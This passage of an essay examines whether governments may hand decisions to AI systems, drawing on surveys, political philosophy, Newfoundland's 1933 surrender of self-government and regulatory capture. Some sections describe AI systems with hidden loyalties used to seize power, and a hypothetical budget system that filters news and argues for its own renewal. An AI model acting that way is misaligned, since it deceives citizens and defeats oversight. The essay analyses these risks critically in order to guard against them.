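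The other survey is from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies public attitudes to AI. It recruited 1,103 people through the online panel Prolific, and says they don't represent the world's population. They all had reliable internet access, and 67% were under 35. Asked how their community should make decisions, only 3.7% wanted to leave them to an AI, and 8.4% to another person. The most popular answer, chosen by 49.7%, was an AI that helps people understand the issues but leaves the decision to them.

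Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. If the same people answered both questions, at most about a tenth of this group wanted an AI to decide. The rest evidently didn't, even though they thought it could do better than their representatives. When asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8% of respondents still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

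*Democracy and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project's review of its year, gives a much higher figure, saying that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. But in the organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 58% is the share who trust AI chatbots more than their representatives. The review may have attached that figure to the wrong question, so 36.6% is the safer figure.

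In other surveys too, support depends on what people are comparing AI with. Газета.Ru's *Каждый второй россиянин готов заменить чиновников искусственным интеллектом* (2026) reports that 55% of working-age Russians surveyed by the recruitment site SuperJob favoured replacing officials with AI. Supporters said that AI doesn't take bribes or get tired. One opponent predicted that new people with access to the settings would simply take the old officials' place. The article doesn't give the sample size, and its percentages don't include anyone who was unsure.

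The Rutgers survey covered particular decisions: hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for medical treatment. Fewer than one American in ten would let AI make the final decision on any of them without human supervision. The sample included adults of all ages but wasn't random. More generally, 64% of Americans in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

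| Survey | What people considered | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Газета.Ru | Replacing officials with AI | 55% |
| Rasmussen Reports | AI controlling most public policy, after a reminder of discontent with politicians | 41% |
| Collective Intelligence Project | An AI making community decisions, as one of several options | 3.7% |
| Rutgers University | AI making the final call in five kinds of decision | Under 10% |

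The samples differ in age and country, but the choices offered probably explain more of the gap. Rasmussen and SuperJob asked people to accept or reject AI as a replacement for politicians and officials. A respondent who was fed up with them could express that only by choosing AI. The Collective Intelligence Project offered a way to use AI without giving up the decision, and half its respondents chose it. The same effect could decide a referendum. A government that wanted voters to approve a full handover to AI could make the present system the only alternative on the ballot, leaving out an AI that only advises.

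By Simmons's distinction, these surveys measure approval of a vague idea, not consent. The respondents gave nobody any authority, and they knew their answers would have no effect. They also didn't know what the system would maximise or who could change its instructions, and the British experiment on feeling in control suggests that a paragraph about the risks can change many people's minds. A government that cited the 41% as a mandate would make the same mistake as one that counted a pensioner's form as her agreement.

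## Whether a people may vote away its power to decide

Suppose the open country's ballot paper had also included a line making the grant permanent and barring any parliament or later vote from undoing it. The vote meets every condition of consent, and 62% again vote yes. These voters deliberately give up the right to take their budget back, whereas the dependent country unintentionally lost the practical ability to do so.

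The endorsement argument can't justify them, because premise 3 requires that a people can still withdraw its authorisation. But a supporter might ask why that premise is necessary. If a people is free to govern itself, perhaps it is also free to give up governing itself.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society should leave adults alone unless they harm others. That made slavery contracts a hard case for him, since a man who sells himself to a willing buyer harms nobody else. Mill still thought that courts were right to treat the contract as void. His argument, in chapter V, has roughly four steps:

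1. Society lets people run their own lives out of respect for their liberty.
2. If someone freely chooses an arrangement, and stays in it when he could leave, that is evidence that it suits him or that he can at least bear it.
3. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty in a single act.
4. Enforcing the contract therefore does nothing for his liberty, which was the reason for respecting his choices. Nor does his staying show that slavery suits him, because he can't leave.

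Mill concludes that freedom can't include the freedom to give it up. He doesn't want to punish a man for signing a contract to become a slave, but the man can walk out the next day and no court will send him back.

Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would let people sell themselves into slavery. People may make some choices that end all their later ones. For example, doctors respect a patient's refusal of a life-saving blood transfusion, but they would give her the blood if she changed her mind in time. A slave contract needs courts and police to force the slave back whenever he changes his mind, for as long as he lives.

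### From one person to a people

A man who sells himself into slavery gives away only his own freedom, but voters who make a permanent grant of power also give away the power of the 38% who voted no and of children who will never get a vote on it. Mill warned in chapter I against treating a people as one person, because those who exercise power are not always those who live under it. His presumption in favour of free choices covers only choices that mainly affect the chooser, so it does not cover the permanent grant. In this respect, his argument is stronger against a people giving up its power than against a man selling himself.

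The comparison with slavery is weaker in another respect, because a slave loses control of his whole life, while citizens under a permanent budget system would still choose their jobs, friends and religion. Mill accepted that people constantly agree to limits on their freedom. He also didn't think every people had to govern itself. He worked for the East India Company for 35 years, and he thought a despot could rightly rule peoples he called barbarians if the aim was to improve them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he wrote that even a free nation could accept a temporary dictator in an extreme emergency, provided the dictator used all his power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom.

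Step 2 carries over best. The 62% vote is good evidence that the system suited most voters on polling day, but if it is still running thirty years later because nobody is allowed to vote on it, its survival isn't evidence that it suits anyone.

The argument doesn't rule out handovers that are merely risky. *On Liberty* also discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If the bridge only might fail, Mill would have others warn him and then let him decide. A five-year grant carries a similar risk, since it could lead to dependence. The permanent grant is certain to take the decision from later voters, because that is part of the proposal on the ballot.

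No court has the authority to declare a whole people's contract void, but Mill's argument can establish that a later majority would wrong nobody by taking the power back.

### Hobbes, Rousseau and the sleeping king

Thomas Hobbes would have held such a vote binding. In *Leviathan* (1651), people escape a state of war by agreeing with one another to authorise a single ruler or assembly. The ruler is not a party to the agreement and so can't break it, and the people can't cancel it merely because they dislike how he governs. Those who voted against him must obey him too. Hobbes had lived through the English Civil War and thought that a ruler couldn't settle disputes if people could take back his power whenever they disagreed with him. His main exception is that subjects no longer have to obey a ruler who can't protect them.

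Jean-Jacques Rousseau argues in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can hand over power but not its will. It can say that it wants what a certain man wants today, but it can't promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow. He adds that a people that simply promises to obey stops being a people. By this standard, voters could adopt a budget that an AI system had written, but they couldn't adopt in advance every budget it would write.

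Both arguments rest on premises that a modern voter might reject. Hobbes assumes that the alternative to an absolute ruler is war, but the invented country's alternative to AI is its own finance ministry. Rousseau assumes that a people has a general will, distinct from what its members happen to want.

Hobbes's earlier book *De Cive* (1642) has a more useful test. He imagines a people that elects a king for life. If the people fix a time and place to meet after his death, they remain sovereign and he only has the use of their power, like ministers who govern while their king sleeps. If they go home without arranging another meeting, they have no way to act as a people again, and the power belongs to the man they elected. In the original open country, the five-yearly renewal vote is such a meeting, and the extra line on the ballot paper cancels it.

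### Popper's paradox and Ulysses's ropes

People who believe the majority should always rule seem obliged to accept the end of majority rule if the majority votes for a tyrant. Karl Popper called this the paradox of democracy in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He avoided it by dropping that principle and treating democracy as a set of institutions that let people get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. Someone who supports those institutions can resist a vote to abolish them without contradicting himself.

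A supporter of the permanent grant can reasonably reply that constitutions bind later majorities too. Americans can't elect a president to a third term, even if most of them want to, and changing that rule requires approval by three quarters of the states. If earlier generations may impose that limit, it isn't obvious why they may not also settle who writes the budget.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) compares rules that limit later choices to the ropes Ulysses had his crew tie around him so he could hear the Sirens' song without steering onto the rocks. Elster later grew more doubtful, and his *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) points out that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, such as their rivals, rather than themselves. Stephen Holmes offers a different defence in "Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy" (1988). He compares constitutional rules to the rules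 of grammar, which restrict what people can say but also make it possible for them to say something. In the same way, there must be settled rules on who votes and when before there can be a majority to obey.

In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Thomas Jefferson argued that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half of all adults alive at any moment would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire within that time. Madison replied that the living inherit benefits from the dead as well as debts, and that letting all laws lapse at once would cause chaos. Madison was probably right about ordinary laws, since a living majority can repeal a law it dislikes. But his reply does little to defend a permanent grant of power to AI, because a later majority could not repeal it.

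Permanently granting an AI the power to decide takes the decision away from voters, unlike limits that protect their later choices. Ulysses's crew untied him once the ship was past the Sirens. If he had given them the ship for good, he would have had no later choices to protect. A term limit bars one candidate but leaves voters free to choose another.

Some rules allow repeal but make it difficult. Suppose 62% of voters adopt the budget system, and the ballot paper sets the threshold for repeal at 75%. Slightly more than a quarter of voters could then keep the system against the wishes of everyone else. At 95%, repeal would be allowed but practically impossible. A reasonable rule of thumb is that ending such an arrangement shouldn't take a larger majority than starting it did.

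### Athens in 411 BC and Berlin in 1933

History offers no clean example of a people granting power permanently, because peoples have usually given up power in a crisis and often with armed men nearby. In 411 BC, two years after Athens lost a huge expedition in Sicily, supporters of oligarchy called an assembly at Colonus, outside the city walls. According to Thucydides, they had already murdered several opponents. The assembly first removed the penalties for proposing an unconstitutional measure. It then gave full power to a council of four hundred men, who could consult a wider body of five thousand whenever they chose. Nobody spoke against the plan. Many of the poorer citizens were away with the fleet at Samos and refused to accept the new government, which fell after about four months.

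The German Reichstag passed the Enabling Act on 23 March 1933, by 444 votes to 94. The Act let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including budgets and laws that departed from the constitution. Storm troopers surrounded the building during the vote. All 81 Communists and 26 Social Democrats were missing, most of them in custody or in hiding. The Act needed a two-thirds majority, which would have been 432 votes if all 647 members had been present, so the absences alone did not decide the result. But in a full chamber, the Act would have failed if 13 of the 444 had voted no, and fear may well have changed more votes than that.

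The Enabling Act also had an expiry date, 1 April 1937. By then Hitler had banned every other party and controlled the Reichstag, which renewed the Act in 1937 and again in 1939. He extended it himself in 1943. An expiry date only helps if the people who decide on renewal are independent of whoever holds the power.

### Newfoundland gives up its parliament

Newfoundland comes closer to a voluntary surrender. In 1933 it was a self-governing dominion, like Canada or New Zealand, with about 280,000 people and a debt it couldn't pay. Frederick Alderdice's party had won 24 of the 27 seats in the Assembly the year before. The Newfoundland and Labrador House of Assembly's *The Debates of the Newfoundland Legislature 1933* (2010) reports that Britain and Canada lent money for the next interest payment on condition that Newfoundland accept a royal commission. None of the commission's three members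 was a Newfoundlander, and it recommended that Britain appoint a government to run the country until it was self-supporting again. The commission blamed corruption for the crisis and ignored the effects of the Depression, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government*.

The legislature met on 27 November, six days after the report appeared, and by 2 December it had voted to abolish itself. It rejected the opposition leader's request for a week's adjournment, according to a newspaper report in the archive Papers Past. There had been talk of a referendum, but Alderdice didn't hold one. "We know what we give up," he told the legislature, and he asked who would hesitate when people were half starved.

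The British Parliament then had to pass a bill to carry out the request. In the debates, members argued over much the same points as the philosophers (Hansard, 1933). Sir Stafford Cripps wanted to "suspend" the constitution for at most three years instead of revoking it. He feared that people without a parliament or even local councils would become less able to govern themselves. J. H. Thomas, the minister responsible, replied that if the bill set an end date, the old politicians would tell everyone to wait the new government out. Members voted 241 to 41 to keep the word "revoke".

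James Maxton proposed that Newfoundlanders first approve the plan in a plebiscite. He objected that the bill would tie them to their creditors for 60 years, about three generations by Jefferson's reckoning. The government answered that a dominion could choose its own way of making a request, and that nearly all Newfoundlanders supported this request. Maxton's amendment lost by 247 votes to 38.

Aneurin Bevan argued that the Newfoundland government could not give its power away permanently, because the people had elected it only for a time. John Locke had similarly written in his *Second Treatise* that a people gives its legislature the power to make laws, not to make legislators. This is a strong objection to what Alderdice did, but it leaves open whether the voters could have given the power away themselves.

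### Who could ask for it back?

The surrender was meant to be temporary. An annex to the bill promised that responsible government, in which ministers answer to an elected legislature, would return once the island was self-supporting, "on request from the people of Newfoundland". But nobody defined "self-supporting" or set out how the people could make a request, so by Hobbes's test the Newfoundlanders had given up power without arranging to meet again. Morgan Jones, a Labour member, asked how Thomas would find out what they wanted when they had no elected assembly. Thomas would promise only that members of the British House of Commons could raise the matter at any time.

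The Commission of Government took office on 16 February 1934. It consisted of the governor, three British commissioners and three from Newfoundland, and the island held no general election for the next 15 years, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949*. Thomas Lodge, one of the first commissioners, called the Commission a "dictatorship" (Overton 1990, *Economic Crisis and the End of Democracy*).

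British ministers turned down one request after another. In Hansard (1936) and Hansard (1938), Malcolm MacDonald told members that Newfoundland was not yet self-supporting. Hansard also records a minister dismissing resolutions from a public meeting because the governor did not consider it "of a representative character". When the Newfoundland Board of Trade petitioned for a royal commission on constitutional change, Clement Attlee described the board in Hansard (1943) as the equivalent of a chamber of commerce. These groups did not represent the whole island, but no other body did either, because the legislature had abolished itself.

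The war removed the other obstacle. Canada and the United States built military bases on the island, which brought full employment, and by 1942 Newfoundland was lending money to Britain. The British government still didn't restore responsible government. According to Hansard (1944), it promised in December 1943 that after the war in Europe it would provide "machinery" for Newfoundlanders to say what form of government they wanted. Britain therefore decided when and how they could express that choice.

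Attlee, by then prime minister, announced an elected National Convention in December 1945. It could recommend options for a referendum but not choose them. A member asked him to guarantee that no British government would ever again take away a people's vote in this way. Attlee answered that he could not pledge future Parliaments (Hansard, 1945). The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart later distinguished between a parliament that always has full power, and so can't bind its successors, and one that can use its power to limit itself for good. Attlee was describing the first kind, but only the second can grant power permanently.

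### The two votes of 1948

The final report of the Newfoundland National Convention (1948) recommended, by 45 votes to none, that voters should choose between responsible government and the Commission. The members rejected a third option, confederation with Canada, by 29 votes to 16. Britain put it on the ballot anyway. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The 1948 Referendums* gives the results:

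| | 3 June | 22 July |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible government | 69,400 (44.6%) | 71,334 (47.7%) |
| Confederation with Canada | 64,066 (41.1%) | 78,323 (52.3%) |
| Commission of Government | 22,311 (14.3%) | Not on the ballot |

Newfoundland joined Canada in March 1949. Its people regained an elected legislature, but as a province rather than as the dominion they had been.

Opponents of confederation felt cheated, with some reason. Britain had promised in 1933 to restore responsible government on request, and 28 of the Convention's 45 voting members said they preferred it. Britain had also long wanted the island to join Canada. But if Britain had followed the Convention's advice, voters could not have chosen confederation, which a majority of them went on to support. Active History's *Newfoundland’s 1948 Referendum* (2018) rejects the charge that Britain fixed the outcome and argues that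 voters understood the question. It puts turnout at 88% in June and 84% in July.

Only one voter in seven wanted to keep the Commission, and not one member of the Convention preferred it to both alternatives. It may have been more popular in 1934, when there was little protest, but without a vote nobody can say when opinion turned. The Commission ended because an elected government in London was willing to honour a vague promise, and because a few members of Parliament had kept asking about it. A country that permanently granted power to an AI system would have no outside parliament where anyone could ask about ending the arrangement.

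### Germany's unamendable clause

West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, was meant to make another Enabling Act legally impossible. Under Article 79(3), even a unanimous parliament can't pass an amendment that affects certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the division of the country into states.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied this protection to budgets. In September 2011, in a case about euro rescue funds, it held that parliament must keep control of fundamental budget decisions and must not transfer that responsibility to others through open-ended authorisations. The case didn't concern software, but permanently giving budget decisions to an AI system would almost certainly fail the same test. A system that only advised would pass, and one that parliament could overrule in practice might pass too.

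Critics object that such a clause itself takes a decision away from the people, and Article 79(3) is open to this charge. A council of 65 voting members drafted the Basic Law and the state parliaments ratified it, without a referendum. Germans can't abolish their federal states by amendment, even though the country would still be a good democracy without them. The critics seem right about that part of the clause, because it protects one generation's preference about how to organise the country rather than later generations' ability to choose.

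But under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses when a constitution that the German people have freely adopted comes into force, so the clause binds parliament more tightly than it binds the people. Lawyers disagree about whether a new constitution would have to respect the same principles.

The objection is much weaker against the part that protects democracy. With such a clause, the invented country's voters could still adopt the budget system and keep it for a century by renewing it every five years. They would lose only the power to stop later voters from reconsidering, which no people needs in order to govern itself.

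## What capture is, and who or what does the capturing

Renewing the budget system every five years protects the public's right to reconsider it, but whoever runs it between renewals makes many small choices that voters never see on a ballot. Together, these choices can move the budget far from what voters approved. Capture occurs when real control shifts in this way from the public to a narrower interest, or to the system's own objective, even if people still vote and parliament still sits.

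Other failures can look the same from outside. Suppose the invented country closes its forty rural clinics.

| How the clinics come to close | What to call it |
|---|---|
| The government tells the districts to accept the closures or lose their pensions | Coercion |
| A property company that wants the land bribes an official to close them | Corruption |
| Parliament wants to keep them, but nobody is left who can rewrite the budget | Dependence |
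| Parties argue about the clinics at an election, and the side that would keep them loses | Political defeat |
| Every new government promises to keep them, but the supplier has set the system to ignore patients' travel time, and the setting never changes | Capture |

Capture can overlap with bribery and dependence. A company might bribe its way to control of an AI system's settings, and dependence makes capture harder to undo. But a country can depend completely on a system that still does what voters asked of it. Political defeat is harder to tell from capture than either, because defeat and capture both leave people living under a policy they dislike. The law professor Lawrence Baxter defines capture as heavily disproportionate influence by one group that improperly disadvantages or excludes others. People who lose a fair election have not been excluded in this sense, since they had a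 hearing and can win next time.

### From railway regulators to whole states

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railways. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, although that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' view more and more as it got older. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that people have cited this letter ever since as proof of capture, although it shows only one interested observer's prediction.

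The economist George Stigler argued in a 1971 article that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. ProMarket (2021) traces his reasoning to Mancur Olson's work on why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a licensing rule costs each of 10 million people €3 a year and brings 100 firms €300,000 each. The firms will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save €3. The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

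Stigler's rule was too sweeping. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman, who accepts that regulations can protect the public and still favour large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. That advantage doesn't show that the established company wrote the regulation.

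Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann (2000), in *Seize the State, Seize the Day*, a World Bank paper on countries moving from communism to market economies, extended the idea of capture from regulators to whole states. Some firms in these countries had shaped the state's rules to their own advantage, doing considerable harm to everyone else. The paper distinguishes this from administrative corruption, such as paying an official to issue a licence. Hellman and colleagues found specific benefits to firms from capturing the state, but none from administrative corruption. They wanted to move business influence into more legitimate channels, with more openness and competition, rather than end it.

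### How much proof a claim of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily, since evidence that justifies suspicion may not prove it. They want a researcher to prove capture by setting out an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, showing that policy moved away from that interest and towards a special interest, and showing that the special interest intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

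The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture exceptionally demanding, because people rarely agree on what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which airlines could enter the US market, comes closest to meeting it. Even there, they say, proof of the industry's role "remains elusive".

Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that one could look for the public interest in statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. This approach works unusually well for AI-managed governance. In the invented country, voters approved a written objective, so an auditor can compare the budget with that objective instead of arguing about what the public wants.

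Requiring intent in the definition of capture works less well. Intent matters for assigning blame, but citizens lose control of their budget even if a supplier's engineers shifted spending by accident. Dropping the requirement makes it easier to call any unwelcome outcome capture, so the other evidence has to be stronger.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. A budget system could be weakly captured and still produce better budgets than the old ministry did. Voters might then sensibly keep it and take back control of its settings.

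### Capture by those who build or run the system

A supplier could change what the system does without altering a word of the objective on the ballot paper.

Somebody has to turn the objective into numbers. If the system values an extra year of life at €50,000 of income, it will close a clinic that costs €70,000 per year of life added. At €100,000, it will keep the clinic open. Somebody also has to choose the data. A system that takes incomes from tax returns will miss people paid in cash, so a policy that helps them may add nothing to its score.

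Default settings can matter even more. Suppose a flood wall costs €100 million today and would prevent €300 million of damage in 30 years' time. The system discounts the future benefit to compare it with the present cost. At 2% a year the benefit is worth about €166 million today and the system approves the wall, but at 5% it is worth about €69 million and the system rejects it. Economists disagree about the right rate, so neither setting is plainly an error. A firm that builds flood walls would prefer 2%. A supplier that wants this year's budget spent on more software might prefer 5%, because fewer long-term projects would compete for the money.

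After the vote, whoever controls the updates could raise the rate from 2% to 5% in one line of a long list of changes. That could be someone at a company, a finance minister, or a state agency like the one that built Diella.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing work by Thomas Metcalf, gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: it changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. It also warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from technology may expose the public to capture instead. All three reasons would apply to a ministry that tried to supervise its budget supplier, especially if the ministry had let its own experts go.

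### What the evidence on AI companies shows

The closest evidence concerns companies' influence over the rules for AI. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to sponsoring research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten were prominent cases of the "revolving door", in which people move between public office and the industry, and four of these involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office.

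Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs, so the number 249 should not be read as an estimate of it. They took 25 of their 100 articles from a collection that researchers had compiled on the subject, and the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion.

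Many of the mechanisms would also fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that exaggerates what its product can do, or complains that a rule is unfair, hasn't captured anything unless policy changes as a result. Even so, the list is useful to a country considering buying a budget system, because its suppliers could use the same methods to weaken the rules on audits and contracts. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, in which an industry gets rules loosened or left unenforced. For example, a supplier that had quietly weakened the duty to publish updates wouldn't have to disclose the one that changed the discount rate.

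### Hidden loyalties

A system with a hidden loyalty has learned to favour one person or group while appearing to serve the institution that owns it. This makes the loyalty harder to find than a discount rate, which anyone with access to the system's settings can read. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, treat such loyalties as one way a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. They recommend that AI developers audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

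Their report is a warning about future systems, and a coup is an extreme case. A budget system might have a smaller loyalty that affected only close decisions. Suppose it chooses between two equally good bids 1,000 times a year, and one bid is always from the same company. A neutral system would choose that company about 500 times. If the budget system chose it 550 times, auditors would have good reason to investigate, since chance would produce a result that high less than once in a thousand years. But if there were only 100 such decisions and the company won 55, auditors could conclude very little, because chance would give it at least 55 wins nearly one year in five.

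The auditors would also need to know which company to check. If they tested fifty companies and investigated any result with a one in twenty chance of arising by luck, they should expect two or three false alarms. The economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, made a similar point about regulation. He said that every policy redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

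### Value capture

The shift can happen without a narrower interest causing it. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes how people with rich or still developing values meet a simplified version of them, often a number, and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it. Two friends of a relative of his spent a European holiday turning down operas and dinners to get more steps on their fitness trackers. They had presumably never decided that walking mattered more than friendship, but they were counting only steps.

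It can happen to governments too. Nguyen takes an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind the index warned in a report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to rise in the ranking, although no reward depended on it.

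The same thing could happen in a health service. A hypothetical ministry puts an AI system in charge of hospital schedules and rewards it for shortening waiting lists. This is sensible at first, because long waits are painful and everyone understands the measure. In 120 hours a week, a surgical team can do 240 half-hour cataract operations or 60 two-hour hip replacements, so the system schedules the cataracts first. It also moves staff out of physiotherapy, because patients who need help to walk after an operation are no longer on a waiting list.

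The national list falls from 100,000 people to 60,000. Newspapers print the figure every month, the ministry promotes managers who bring it down, and the parties compete over who would get it to 50,000. Officials and voters once wanted people to recover and live well, but after a few years they judge health care by the length of the list. A candidate who wants more physiotherapy has no comparable figure to cite. Parliament could easily change the system's objective, but few members now see anything wrong with it.

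A manager who shortens the list only to earn a bonus is responding to an incentive. Nguyen distinguishes this from capture using the example of American law schools, many of which dropped their own missions after a magazine began to rank them. Administrators may have had no choice, because a lower rank meant fewer donations and students. Many applicants, however, came to care about the rank itself. The health service's managers and voters are captured in the same way when they would want a shorter list even if nothing depended on it.

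This could have happened to officials in the ministry even if they sincerely denied it and said they cared about patients' health. In the form Nguyen calls application capture, people keep stating their old values but use the number whenever they have to judge a particular case. With a controlled proxy, the ministry would instead use the list from day to day but check regularly whether hip patients could walk a year later, and change the target if they couldn't.

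Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always bad, and he stresses that people often agree to it. For example, they buy fitness trackers because they want the motivation. He mainly objects that a number designed for use across a large institution will fit particular people and places badly. He is undecided about whether value capture also undermines autonomy.

The problem for democratic control is more direct. Once voters want what the system measures, congruence between opinion and policy rises and the health service looks more democratic, but partly because opinion has moved towards the policy. A defender could correctly point out that people have always learned what to want from their institutions, and Nguyen agrees that most values start from outside. Capture differs from ordinary learning in whether people go on to question and adapt those values.

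Letting voters choose the measure themselves wouldn't be enough. Nguyen calls a related problem value swamping, in which people help set a shared target, but because it has to work at a large scale, it leaves out whatever is hard to count. In an example based on his own university, humanities staff wanted to protect creative work but settled on goals such as 5% more posts, because a changing group of colleagues could track those for years. He accepts this loss for some large common projects, such as vaccination. "Higher incomes and longer lives" fits on a ballot paper for the same reason, and leaves out much of what the voters who approved it care about.

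AI might reduce the problem, since a language model could read a million patients' accounts of their recovery instead of counting names on a list. But Revel and Pénigaud's objection about opacity would then apply, because the model's reading would be harder to check than a count, which any journalist can repeat.

### Is capture only a name for losing?

People who lose an argument about public spending have an obvious motive to claim that somebody captured the system. Supporters of AI-managed governance could fairly object that this claim is impossible to disprove, since every budget leaves someone worse off and every setting suits someone. Three observable signs of capture help to answer that objection.

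Capture depends partly on who can change the AI system's objective and defaults. If parliament can alter the discount rate, and has staff who can explain the effects of a change, the rate is a political choice even if ministers rarely discuss it. If only the supplier can alter it, parliament can debate the rate but can't decide it.

Another piece of evidence is who gains from the default settings. It is weak on its own, as Noll's warning and the drug rules show, but stronger when the same party gains from many unrelated settings, chose them itself, and resists publishing them.

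The clearest sign of capture is a default that never changes, even when its supporters lose elections. Suppose two countries' systems both use a rate of 5%. In one, parties that favour 5% have won the last three elections, and people who want more flood walls keep losing. They may be right about flood walls, but they have been outvoted. In the other, parties that promised 2% won all three elections, and the rate is still 5%. There, the people who complain of capture won the vote, so nobody can dismiss them as bad losers. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a court ruling or a government that changed its mind after seeing the costs, but the government should be able to give it.

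Elections are a poor test for value capture, because there may be no party left that opposes the measure. A better test is how the health ministry responds when the waiting list improves but patients' health does not. Suppose the list shrinks by a tenth in a year when fewer hip patients can walk unaided. A ministry still in charge of its target would consider changing it. If the ministry instead announces a record year, and the opposition complains only that the list should have shrunk faster, then shortening the list has replaced improving patients' health as the goal.

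## Approval shaped by the system that is approved

Voters who have learned to judge health care by the length of a waiting list will probably approve of the system that shortens it. The problem goes further in the shaped case, because the system chooses the news people see and its objective rewards approval. If support rises from 62% on polling day to 80% a few years later, the government can cite the polls as proof that people want the system, even though the system helped to produce those results.

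### Williams's principle

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a state must offer the people it rules a justification they can accept. Otherwise it merely dominates them, as Sparta dominated the Helots, the people it forced to work its land. But a state that controls schools and broadcasters can produce the acceptance it needs. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), Williams therefore added the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance.

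Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) contains a version of this test that people can apply to themselves. Williams imagines disadvantaged people whose instructors have taught them that their society is just. When they ask why they believe this, they find that they are relying on the instructors, whose authority comes from the same society. If they find that they believe it only because of someone's power, they have no reason to keep believing it. For AI-managed governance, the test is whether people would still accept the arrangement if they understood how they came to accept it.

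Suppose a woman in the shaped country learns that journalists wrote 100 stories about hospitals last month, 60 favourable and 40 unfavourable. The system showed her 19 of the favourable stories and one of the unfavourable ones. Every story was true, but she had concluded from what she saw that almost everyone gets good care, and she now has to reconsider.

This is manipulation, which means getting people's agreement by bypassing or misleading their judgement. It doesn't require a lie. If a minister had quoted the same 19 stories in a speech, he would have been trying to persuade her, but she would have known whose case she was hearing and could have looked for the other side.

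### Doesn't all education shape belief?

Schools teach children to obey the law, and states decide much of what schools teach. *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops* (Newey, 2019) argues that Williams's principle could therefore reject people's acceptance even when there is no good reason to reject it. Schools may also force children to learn Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, but nobody doubts Boyle's law for that reason.

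A pupil can check Boyle's law with a syringe and a pressure gauge, without trusting her teacher. She has no similar way to check a lesson about the government's wisdom if the government also controls the newspapers and the statistics office. People need to be able to assess what they have learned without relying on the power in question. The open country's voters can do this using their independent newspapers and statistics office.

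Newey also reads the principle as a question about what people would have accepted if their rulers had been unable to use force on them. He thinks this question has no clear answer, since a citizen might have accepted the regime in some such circumstances and rejected it in others. The version about understanding is less open to this objection because it starts from the beliefs people actually have and adds a fact about where those beliefs came from.

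Newey also argues that people's politics tend to decide whether they regard other people's acceptance as genuine. If a system had shaped public opinion in a country, the country's supporters would call its news balanced, while its opponents would call it propaganda. Newey uses the term "power loop" for when an authority justifies itself to the people it has power over, and the justification is itself an exercise of that power. If the budget system wrote a leaflet in favour of its own renewal, it would create a power loop. Newey says such a justification raises the same question it was meant to settle, but he doesn't say it must fail.

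### Influence without domination

Williams was a political realist, which here means he wanted to judge politics by standards drawn from politics itself rather than from morality. His main standard was the difference between ruling people and dominating them. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the critical theory principle doesn't track this difference.

In Aytac's example, a ruler discriminates against one group, the outsiders. As a result, the rest of the population, the insiders, come to share an identity with her, and they accept her rule only because of that shared identity. Their acceptance fails Williams's test because her power produced it, but she hasn't coerced them. Their bias is a fault in their reasoning rather than something she has done to them. Similarly, a citizen who sees the police arrest a violent man may become careless about other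 dangers, but that doesn't mean the police dominate her.

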